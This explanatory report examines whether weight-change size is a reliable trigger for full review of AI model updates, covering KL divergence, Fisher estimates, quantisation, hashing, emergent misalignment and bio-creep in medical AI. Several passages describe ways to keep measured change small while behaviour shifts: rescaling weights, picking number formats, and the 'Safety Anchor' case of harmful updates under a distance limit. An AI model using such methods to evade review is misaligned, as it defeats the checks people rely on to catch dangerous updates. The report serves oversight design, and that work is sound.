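Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the reference weights and moves them in small steps, so reviewers are unlikely to see many harmless updates with enormous distances. A more serious problem is that the measured distance depends on how the developer happened to write the reference version. Suppose an update adds 1 to a in the tiny network:

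| Reference version | Output for an input of 1, before and after | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 3 | 6 to 9 | 28% |
| a = 0.2, b = 30 | 6 to 36 | 3% |

The change with the smaller relative distance has ten times the effect. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes a related problem in training, where two equivalent networks can compute very different functions after a single update. A developer could rescale a model before its full review so that later changes look smaller.

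### Changes of equal size with unequal effects

Two updates can have the same number and size of changes but very different effects. Suppose the last step of a model determines whether it answers a dangerous request. This step multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by its own weight, then adds the products and a fixed constant to get a score, s. Every input and weight is either 1 or −1. The probability of answering is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). For one dangerous request, the score is −5, so the probability is 0.7%.

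Suppose an update moves every weight by 0.01, up where the input is 1 and down where it is −1. Each weight adds 0.01 to the score, so the score rises by 10, from −5 to 5, and the probability rises to 99.3%. If the update instead moves each weight by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The score typically shifts by 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.3, and the probability stays around 1% or less. Both updates alter every weight, with a largest change of 0.01 and a relative distance of 1%.

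The gap widens as models grow. With a million such weights, an aligned change of 0.001% would raise the score by 10. A limit low enough to block that change would also block almost any ordinary training.

Training tends to produce aligned changes because it adjusts each weight in the direction that improves the model's output on the training examples. Adding random noise to a model is therefore a poor way to test how large an update it can tolerate. An aligned change can also be hard to detect in tests. For a request with unrelated inputs, the aligned update above would shift the score by only about 0.3, so it could reverse one refusal and leave nearly all the others unchanged.

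*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) calculates how a layer inside a larger network responds directly to a weight change by multiplying that change by the layer's inputs. The calculation assumes that those inputs stay fixed, so it doesn't guarantee how the whole edited model will behave.

### KL divergence

KL divergence avoids these problems by comparing the models' outputs. For a given prompt, it uses the probabilities that the old and new models assign to each possible response, y, and adds up over all responses:

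KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(y) × ln(p_old(y) ÷ p_new(y))

The KL divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. Suppose the old model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. If the new model gives "yes" 60%, the divergence is about 0.02, and if it gives "yes" 90%, the divergence is about 0.51. Swapping the old and new models in the last case gives 0.37, so a rule has to specify the order.

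A limit on KL divergence also limits how much other measures of behaviour can change. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, apply a standard inequality to the share of responses that a judge labels unsafe. If the average KL divergence is at most k, that share can change by no more than √(k ÷ 2) on the same kind of prompts. A KL limit of 0.02 therefore allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a change of no more than 1 point, the limit must be 0.0002, which is very strict because divergence adds up over all the words in a response.

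### Estimating KL divergence from the weights

For small changes, a reviewer can estimate the KL divergence from the weights:

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

Here Δ is the list of all the weight changes and F is the Fisher information matrix of the reference version. To calculate F, an engineer samples many responses from the reference model. For each response, the engineer works out how strongly a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the logarithm of its probability. The entry of F for a pair of weights is the average product of their two sensitivities. With only two weights, the formula becomes:

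KL ≈ ½(F₁₁Δ₁² + 2F₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ + F₂₂Δ₂²)

The first and last terms give more importance to weights that affect the output more. The middle term accounts for changes that reinforce each other or cancel out. The formula therefore depends on the direction of the change. In the example of the dangerous request, it gives about 0.33 for the aligned change and 0.0003 for the random one. It also handles rescaling. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) proves that the Fisher measure of a very small change stays the same however the weights are written.

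The approximation fails when the weights move too far. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) describes it as a distance between "very close" values. The true KL divergence for the aligned change is about 4.9, or 15 times the estimate. The formula can also overestimate the change. If the tiny network jumped from a = 2, b = 3 to a = 0.2, b = 30, the formula would give a large value, although the network's output would stay the same.

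F also reflects only the prompts used to compute it. If an update makes a model obey harmful requests after a rare code phrase, and no prompt contains that phrase, the estimate may barely reflect the change. Latif and colleagues warn that weights can move a long way in directions that F gives little importance. In their experiments, they trained with a safety prompt that ordinary users wouldn't supply, so a small KL divergence in training didn't limit the change in ordinary chats.

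Cost is another obstacle. F has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, or about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. There are shortcuts, but they lose information:

- Keeping only the diagonal entries (F₁₁, F₂₂ and so on) removes the terms for pairs of weights. In the example of the dangerous request, this gives the aligned and random changes exactly the same score.
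- The "empirical Fisher" uses responses from an existing dataset, which saves sampling new ones from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that it equals the true matrix if the dataset's responses follow the model's own probabilities, which they often won't.

An auditor who already has Δ can calculate ΔᵀFΔ without storing the whole matrix, but still has to run the reference model on many prompts and compute its sensitivities. Running both models and comparing their outputs usually takes less work, measures the KL divergence directly, and works for large changes too. The Fisher approximation is therefore more useful for explaining why direction matters than for screening updates.

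*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL divergence predicted the loss of old skills better than any weight distance tested, but *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a less consistent relationship.

### Why general guarantees are too loose

Ideally, a weight-change threshold would come with a mathematical guarantee that the change in behaviour is at most some constant times the change in the weights. Researchers can derive such constants for some networks by calculating the most that each layer could amplify a change and multiplying the results, but the product becomes enormous.

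Bernstein and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for simple layered networks. Their formula multiplies two parts. If every weight matrix in a 32-layer network changes by 1%, the first part is 1.01³² − 1, or about 37%. The second part depends on how unevenly each matrix stretches its inputs. If the greatest stretch is ten times the smallest for every matrix, this part is at least 100³², or 10⁶⁴. The bound therefore allows the output to change by more than 10⁶³ times its original size, which is too loose to rule out any change that matters.

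Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have the same problem. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) redesigned a 145-million-weight transformer so that they could calculate a limit on its sensitivity. Ordinary transformers have no such limit because their attention mechanism can be arbitrarily sensitive. When they held the limit below 10, the redesigned model predicted 21% of words or word pieces correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴.

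These figures are for changes to the model's input, but sensitivity to the weights is closely related. A weight change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, and those layers can amplify the change. If the constant for weight changes were near 10²⁶⁴, a meaningful guarantee would require a change smaller than the smallest step a typical weight file can record, so only an identical model would pass.

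Real models usually operate far from this worst case. *FragileFlow* (2026) calls such bounds "explicit but conservative" and offers an alternative based on the model's sensitivity near its current weights. The alternative gives more realistic numbers, but it is only an approximation if the reviewer ignores how that sensitivity changes as the weights change.

### Number formats and rounding

The share of weights that an update changes depends heavily on how precisely the computer stores them. Developers often keep a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, FP32, but run the model in a less precise 16-bit format, BF16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that BF16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.5, for example, has to move by about 0.002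 before its BF16 copy changes. The FP32 copy still accumulates smaller changes, which can eventually add up to enough to change the BF16 copy.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of weights altered by updates to a 30-billion-weight Qwen model during reinforcement learning. The average update altered 99.46% of the weights in FP32, but 2.43% in FP16 and 0.61% in BF16, both 16-bit formats, and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8. A 5% limit on the share altered would therefore block the update in FP32 and allow it in the other three formats.

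Reviewers also have to decide how close two numbers must be to count as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because larger BF16 numbers are spaced further apart. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Using a tolerance that scales with the weight, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning altered about 8–64% of the weights in the models they examined, while supervised fine-tuning altered 81% or more.

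Rounding can also create differences without any training. Converting a model from FP32 to BF16 changes nearly every stored number, by up to about 0.4%. If an engineer merges a rank-8 adapter and rounds the result, the rounding errors can push the rank of the difference close to its maximum, so it makes more sense to count the patterns that account for most of the change than to use the exact rank. Whichever measure a rule uses, it should require both versions to be in the same specified number format.

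### Changed architectures and missing files

None of these distances works for the whole model if its architecture has changed. If a developer adds layers or new vocabulary, a reviewer can compare the parts that both versions share, but this leaves out the new parts, which may cause most of the change in behaviour. Pruning is easier to handle because the reviewer can treat deleted weights as zeros. A smaller model distilled from a larger one may have no matching weights at all. A weight-change rule would need a default for such cases, and full review is the safest choice.

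Missing files can also prevent a comparison, even for researchers. Latif and colleagues wanted to measure how far their training method had moved the weights, but couldn't because the released files didn't include the trained weights. A developer that doesn't want to hand over its weights could let an auditor run the comparison on the developer's computers and take away only the result. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the files were the right ones.

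### Proving that nothing changed

A cryptographic hash can show that a file is the same one that passed review. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The reviewer records the approved version's code, and anyone with the current file can later recalculate it and check that it matches. The developer can publish the code without revealing the weights.

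A hash shows whether a file has changed but not by how much. Correcting one weight changes the hash, and so does retraining the whole model. The hash can also change when the weights haven't, for example if the developer splits the same weights across a different number of files. To avoid false alarms, a scheme could require developers to put the weights in a standard order and format before calculating the hash.

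The hash must also cover everything else that determines how the model runs, including any LoRA adapter, its scaling setting and the system prompt. A hash of only the original weights would still match after an operator switched adapters.

Hashes can also help verify small updates. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the positions and new values of the changed weights, and the recipient uses them to rebuild the new BF16 version exactly. For one update to a 7-billion-weight model, this cut the transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. A reviewer who holds the approved version could apply such a list and check the hash of the result to confirm that the list was complete.

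A matching hash doesn't prove that a company's servers are using the approved file. To verify that, the reviewer would need access to the servers or trustworthy evidence of which file they have loaded.

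## Does a small weight change mean a small change in behaviour?

A small weight change does not reliably mean a small change in behaviour. Researchers have produced broad misbehaviour with very small adapters and ruined a model's text by deleting individual weights. Conversely, compression can change almost every weight and leave most answers unchanged. Weight measures work better for comparing updates made to the same model by the same method, where larger changes tend to have larger effects, though the evidence for this comes from a few small studies.

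### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also became misaligned on unrelated questions, while matched control models did not. Turner and colleagues later produced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, using an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights. The researchers trained it on risky financial advice, then asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another model scored the replies for alignment and coherence. With both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter, the share of coherent but misaligned replies rose sharply once training on the risky advice began.

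A rank-1 adapter for a single 5,120 × 5,120 matrix contains 10,240 trained numbers, less than a millionth of the weights in a model of this size. It would pass a limit on rank or on the number of trained parameters, but it might exceed a limit on distance, because Rao and colleagues used a scaling setting of 256, which can move the affected weights far from their original values.

An ordinary safety test could also have missed the problem. Rao and colleagues tried StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The retrained model mainly gave bad answers to innocent questions, and its answers to harmful ones had barely changed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect varies across evaluation questions, so a short list may not reveal it.

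The effect isn't limited to small models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The adapter also doesn't have to modify every part of the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an adapter limited to two of the seven types of weight matrix in each layer, which still produced a broad misalignment rate of 26.7%. When the researchers stopped the weights from moving along a direction associated with the misalignment, the rate was 26.6%. A reviewer who monitored only that direction would have seen no weight change, even though the behaviour changed about as much as before.

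Some of the evidence on emergent misalignment is fragile. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good advice realigned a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. The turn appeared in the first round of training but not in later ones, so it would make a poor warning sign.

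Even light fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes this to the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance.

### Super weights

Some weights matter far more than the rest. Yu and colleagues (2025) called them super weights and found that removing one can make a language model generate useless text.

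In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models, setting to zero the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each next word or piece of a word. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so it was doing little better than picking at random. In the smaller OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from about 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

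The relative distance moved in such a test is tiny because the test changes so few of the model's billions of weights. A limit on the largest single change might catch the change, since super weights are unusually large. But Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed very large weights in five other models and measured no effect. Those models may have no super weights, or size alone may be a poor way to find them. Either way, a limit on the largest change would have raised five false alarms.

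A second experiment is closer to an ordinary update, since developers rarely delete super weights on purpose. Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on the science test fell from about 61% to 26% when they trained the largest weights, but rose to 64% when they trained the same number chosen at random from the layers where super weights mostly occur. Counting the altered weights would not distinguish the harmful update from the helpful one.

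### Thirteen trained numbers

Small updates can also make a model much more capable, which matters to a reviewer because the added capability may carry new risks. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers in an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%.

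In a second experiment, the researchers trained on harder problems and averaged the results over six maths benchmarks. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised the average from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training only 13 numbers raised it to 50.1%, about two-thirds of that improvement.

Each of the 13 trained numbers controls a fixed pattern of weight changes, and many matrices share the same numbers, so merging the adapter can alter a large part of the model, not just 13 weights. A rule based on the adapter's size, here 26 bytes, would be a very poor guide to the result.

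Which weights change also matters, at least in reinforcement learning. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained only 10,000 adapter entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With random entries, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 17.4% to 18.8%. With entries selected because they had received a consistent training signal in a short trial, it reached 43.6%, slightly above the 41.4% from training the full adapter. The selected entries moved about 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones in the reinforcement learning runs, a much smaller gap than the one in accuracy. In supervised fine-tuning, random and selected entries gave similar results.

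Measuring each layer separately doesn't solve the problem. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer coding model, trained with reinforcement learning towards different goals. The total weight difference was almost the same in nearly every layer. But when the researchers swapped layers between the versions, those in the first and last quarters had almost no effect on behaviour. The middle 32 layers accounted for the whole shift, and eight of them accounted for about half of it.

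### Compression changes many weights and few answers

Quantisation stores weights at lower precision, so it changes almost all of them. If the weights follow a bell curve and an engineer rounds them in groups of 128, a rough calculation puts the relative distance between the original and rounded weights at about 0.6% for 8-bit rounding and about 10% for 4-bit rounding.

Quantisation often has little effect on average accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantisation methods on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's. One 8-bit method left nearly every individual answer unchanged, even though it altered almost every weight.

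With the other methods, up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, changes that Dutta and colleagues call "flips". Usama and Qadir saw the same pattern after fine-tuning.

Flips mostly cancel out because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. Rounding the weights slightly shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model's answer changes if the top two were close. When Dutta and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model to 4 bits, 5% of its correct answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. The gains and losses were still roughly equal, because the original model had more correct answers than incorrect ones and only some of the changed incorrect answers became correct.

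*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that equal average accuracy doesn't guarantee that individual answers stay the same, so a customer who relies on particular answers can't judge a compressed model by its average score.

The number of bits isn't a reliable guide to the damage either. Dutta and colleagues applied two 8-bit methods to the chat model Yi-34B. One changed 1.6% of the answers that had been correct on a broad knowledge test, and the other 36.4%. Both methods also round the intermediate values the model calculates while it runs, and comparing weight files wouldn't show the effect of that rounding.

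Still, compression offers some support for measuring the size of a weight change. Within a single compression method, fewer bits generally meant more flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found the same pattern across a series of rounding levels. At 2 bits, the model's top choice for the next word or word piece changed 94–100% of the time. A very large rounding error is a good reason to expect trouble, but a moderate one is much less informative.

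### What reinforcement learning does to the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often leaves most of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning altered about 85–94% of the weights in the models they examined. The share of altered weights is not evidence that reinforcement learning is the milder kind of update.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured two very different updates that left almost the same share of weights unchanged. The first turned a base model into a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, through about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and left 86% of the weights unchanged. The second used human or automated preferences between answers to refine a version of Llama 3 that already followed instructions, and left 86.5% unchanged.

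The share of weights left unchanged depends heavily on how familiar the training text is to the model. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights didn't change. Preference training on less familiar text left only about 7% unchanged. So this share may depend more on where the training data came from than on what the model learned.

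The BF16 format also hides many small weight changes by rounding them away. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning in FP32, the models performed identically, but most of the weights changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues showed that the altered weights matter. They repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched or beat the fully trained ones on every test reported, and at least 90% of their weights ended up the same as in the original runs. An auditor can therefore use a list of altered weights to see where an update took effect, even though the length of the list is a poor measure of risk.

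### Which measure best predicts lost abilities?

Shenfeld and colleagues made the most direct comparison of weight measures with output measures. They wanted to know what predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. Training large models many times is expensive, so they ran the full comparison on a small image network. They first trained it to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, in various ways, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

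For each measure, they calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve could explain. An R² of 1 would mean that the curve predicted forgetting perfectly.

| Measure of the update | R² for forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old to new | 0.96 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, by the most it can stretch an input | 0.58 |
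| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

All three weight measures predicted forgetting to some degree, but none did nearly as well as KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some models forgot after small weight changes, while others changed a lot without forgetting. The Fisher-weighted measure did better than the simple sum, but it needed examples of the old task.

KL divergence predicts forgetting less well in language models. Its R² fell to 0.71 in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost abilities across several models, training methods and datasets. The predictions are weaker partly because both teams measured divergence on the task the model was learning, while the losses occurred on other tasks.

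The best output measure also depends on what a reviewer wants to predict. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. If "yes" falls from 60% to 50% and "no" rises from 40% to 50%, total variation is 0.1. In Felicio's study of 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of changed word choices was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked 11% of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation. Total variation therefore predicted changed choices better than KL divergence, although it was worse at predicting forgetting in the image network.

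### Where weight distance gave a useful warning

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour of a weight measure. Sheikh trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on 579 correct solutions to maths problems, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 correct solutions, once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems, so their accuracy didn't distinguish them.

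The difference appeared when Sheikh trained both copies a little more on everyday instructions unrelated to maths. The copy that had seen repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other stayed at about 95%. In a harsher version of the test, the first copy fell to 59.3%.

Sheikh then looked back at 18 models from these experiments and compared how far each had moved from its weights before the extra training. The models that had seen solutions about eight times had moved by 2.0–2.8% and lost 12 to 62 points in the harsher test. The others had moved by 1.2% or less and lost at most 1.7 points. Any limit between 1.2% and 2.0% would have separated the two groups.

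Sheikh also predicted in advance that the weights of a model trained on five repetitions would change by about 1.4%. They changed by 1.35%, and the model lost 9.5 points, which put it between the groups on both measures.

In one case, the weight measure was a better guide than a measure of outputs. Sheikh trained another model on answers chosen to be especially predictable. Its outputs shifted about three-quarters as far as the fragile model's, which would have suggested a problem, but its weights moved by only 0.61% and it proved robust.

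These results are encouraging but narrow. Sheikh found the separation after the experiments were over, and counting how many times each model was trained on its text would have worked equally well. Among the fragile models, distance didn't predict the size of the loss. The limit also wouldn't transfer to other kinds of update. By the rough calculation above, 4-bit compression moves a model by about 10%, so a limit of 1.5% would block it even when it did little harm.

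*TensorMutation* (2026), a study of other deep learning models, provides similar evidence. It describes a tool that predicts how faults introduced in training would change a model's weights. Within a single test case, predictions that were more accurate about the direction of the weight change also tended to reproduce the faults' effects on behaviour more accurately, but only weakly, with typical correlations of 0.24 and 0.34 for two versions of the tool. Across different test cases there was practically no relationship, with a correlation of about −0.1.

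A developer could therefore reasonably use weight distance to rank updates to one model, provided they all use similar training, and start by reviewing the update that changed the weights most. Most routine updates may well be harmless, and even a weak ranking would direct scarce review time better than chance. There is much less support for a single limit on weight distance across all models and methods.

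### Hit rates and miss rates

A trigger's hit rate is the share of harmful updates it sends to full review, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. None of these studies measured either rate for the updates a commercial model ordinarily receives.

Shenfeld and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer makes 100 updates and wants to catch the 5 that damage old abilities most. It sends the 20 with the largest weight changes to full review. If weight change and damage both follow a bell curve, and are as closely related as in the image network, the results would be:

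| How the developer chooses 20 updates | Hit rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 80% |
| Largest sum of absolute weight changes | About 67% | About 33% |
| Largest Fisher-weighted change | About 85% | About 15% |

About 16 of the 20 full reviews would still be unnecessary under either weight measure.

These hit rates are probably too high for real language models. The image network had only one new task to learn, whereas a developer's updates vary in purpose and method. Even KL divergence was a weaker predictor in language models, and weight distance may well be too. The estimate also covers only lost abilities, not new misbehaviour such as emergent misalignment, which a small adapter can cause.

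On Sheikh's 18 models, the hit rate was 100% with no false alarms, but the sample is too small to rely on. If 9 of the models had been fragile, for instance, catching all 9 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 28%. The models were also very similar to one another, so the result is even less informative about other updates.

The evidence therefore supports reviewing an update more closely when its weight change is large, but it doesn't support treating a small change as proof of safety, because nobody has shown a low miss rate across the kinds of update that developers release.

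### Can an update stay below the limit and still do harm?

All these estimates assume that nobody is designing an update to pass the test. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that a model's rate of harmful responses could rise from 8% to 73% while its distance from the original weights stayed almost constant, at about 0.9. Ordinary harmless training moved the weights further, by more than 2.

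In that experiment, lowering the limit enough to stop the harmful model would have stopped the harmless ones first, adding unnecessary reviews. Ranking the updates by distance would have been worse than choosing at random, because the most dangerous one would have come near the bottom of the list.

A developer could end up in a similar position without bad intentions. If full review takes months and a small weight change avoids it, engineers will tend to favour training methods and settings that keep the measured change low. Some of those choices may also reduce the change in behaviour, but others, such as the number format, may only lower the measurement. Researchers measured the relationship between weight distance and behaviour before the rule existed, and these choices could weaken it.

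## How can many small approved updates add up to a large unreviewed change?

Small updates can add up to a large unreviewed change when a reviewer compares each new version only with the one just before it. Each update passes without anyone assessing the total change. How far a model can drift this way depends on whether its updates push in the same direction and on which earlier version serves as the reference.

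### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose a developer releases 50 updates, each of which moves the model's weight vector by 1% of its original length. The model ends up 50% away from where it started if every update pushes in the same direction, but only about 7% away if the directions are random. With billions of weights, random directions are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so the squares of the distances add up instead of the distances themselves, and √50 × 1% is about 7%.

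Even a slight tendency for updates to point in the same direction makes the total change much larger. If the cosine of the angle between any two updates is 0.1 (where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction), 50 updates of 1% each add up to √(50 + 50 × 49 × 0.1) × 1%, or about 17%. Updates with a common aim, such as making the model a little better at coding every month, seem more likely to share a direction than unrelated fixes. In all these cases, a limit of 2% per update would let all 50 through.

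Performance can drift in the same way, as with the X-ray classifier described earlier. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, 20 updates could lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 70%. Applying the same limit to a comparison with the first version would keep accuracy at 89% or above.

### Non-inferiority tests

A rule that lets a new version be slightly worse usually relies on a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use these tests for treatments that are cheaper or easier to take than existing ones and only need to be nearly as effective. They choose in advance the largest loss they will accept, called the margin. For an AI model, the reviewer starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it. In symbols, the developer has to show that:

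accuracy of new version − accuracy of old version > −margin

Suppose the margin is one point, and the developer runs both versions on the same 10,000 questions. The new version scores 0.4 points lower, and 6.5% of the answers switch between right and wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to +0.1 points. The whole interval lies above −1, so the update passes. If the same percentages came from only 1,000 questions, the interval would run from about −2.0 to +1.2, and the update would fail.

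An ordinary significance test on those 1,000 questions would show no significant drop, and a careless reviewer might take that as proof that the update is harmless. In a non-inferiority test, the update fails if there is too little evidence to rule out an unacceptable drop.

The test has two weaknesses when a reviewer uses it repeatedly. It allows a loss within the margin every time, and each time it has some chance of passing a version that is worse than the margin permits. If each unacceptable version has a chance η of passing, the chance that at least one of G such versions passes is 1 − (1 − η)^G, as Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) explain in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. With η at 2.5%, this is about 40% for 20 such versions and 92% for 100.

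### A simulation of "bio-creep"

In drug research, bio-creep is the gradual decline caused by repeated non-inferiority trials. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) examines whether medical AI could decline in the same way. It responds to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which didn't specify how a change control plan should test updates.

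Feng and colleagues treated approval as a sequence of hypothesis tests. At each time point the manufacturer proposes a new version, and the approval policy tests it on patient data collected after the proposal, so the manufacturer can't have trained on that data. They measured sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of five percentage points for each. To be acceptable, an update had to be within the margin on both measures and better on at least one. They compared six policies:

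- **No updates:** the original version stays in use.
- **Approve everything:** no testing.
- **Latest version:** test each update against the most recently approved version, with a 5% error rate per test.
- **Original version:** test each update against the first version, with the same error rate.
- **Bad approval count (BAC):** test each update against every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time points.
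- **Bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR):** make the same comparisons, but allow more errors when the software has recently shown clear improvements.

Under the last two policies, a bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. Under BAC, each proposal uses part of the 0.2 allowance, and that part becomes available again once the test leaves the window. The manufacturer compares the update with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure, so it can make many comparisons without dividing the allowance among them. Under BABR, the manufacturer gains extra allowance by showing that a version is superior to the previous "benchmark", the last version with a proven improvement.

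The table shows average sensitivity over 50 runs of each simulation in a preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019). Specificity followed much the same pattern. The first two columns of results are for the last version approved. The other two are averages over the whole period, so they reflect how quickly patients benefited.

| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Rise and fall, final | More training data, average | Large improvements, average |
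|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the gradual decline, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating each time. Every step was within the rules, but each pair of steps left both measures 1.25 points lower. Under the latest-version policy, the manufacturer got about nine updates approved over 200 time points, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points. Under the three policies that compared updates with older versions, they fell by about one point or less.

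Feng and colleagues designed this simulation to cause bio-creep, so it shows that the decline is possible but not how common it is. The decline could happen without bad intentions, for example if a manufacturer used fewer measurements from each patient to make its software cheaper.

The second simulation showed a weakness in comparing new versions only with the original. The proposed versions improved for 15 time points, then alternately worsened and improved for ten time points at a time. The original version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so after the software improved, a new version could lose much of the gain and still pass. The original-version policy approved about 42 updates and ended at 74.9%, while the latest-version policy had the best result, ending at 80.1%.

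### The price of stricter approval

The stricter policies delayed good updates. In the third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model as more patient data came in. Every policy that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 95% by the end. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under BAC and BABR, 84.0% under the latest-version policy, and 92.2% when every update was approved without testing. Patients who arrived early would have been better off if the updates had not been tested, although nobody could have known in advance that the updates would be good.

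The loss was similar when each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures. Average sensitivity was 1.4 to 1.8 points lower under BABR and BAC than under the latest-version policy. Feng and colleagues also report a four-point gap between the final versions under BABR and the latest-version policy, but both are about 80% in the preprint's results.

Neither strict policy offers permanent protection. An allowance of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 time points could still add up to about two over 150. If the allowance instead covered an unlimited period, the manufacturer would use it up and later updates would have little chance of approval. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

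The guarantees also assume that the ranking of the versions stays fairly stable. In a final simulation, the versions' relative performance kept changing, so some bad updates looked good when the manufacturer tested them. Under BAC, sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that never changed.

Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues (2021) and Rose (2021) each published a *Discussion* of the study, describing difficulties that arise in real-world settings. In their *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021), Feng and colleagues agreed that the work would need substantial extensions to show whether such policies could be safe in practice. They stood by their narrower finding that a seemingly harmless policy can allow bio-creep even when the patient data is representative and stable.

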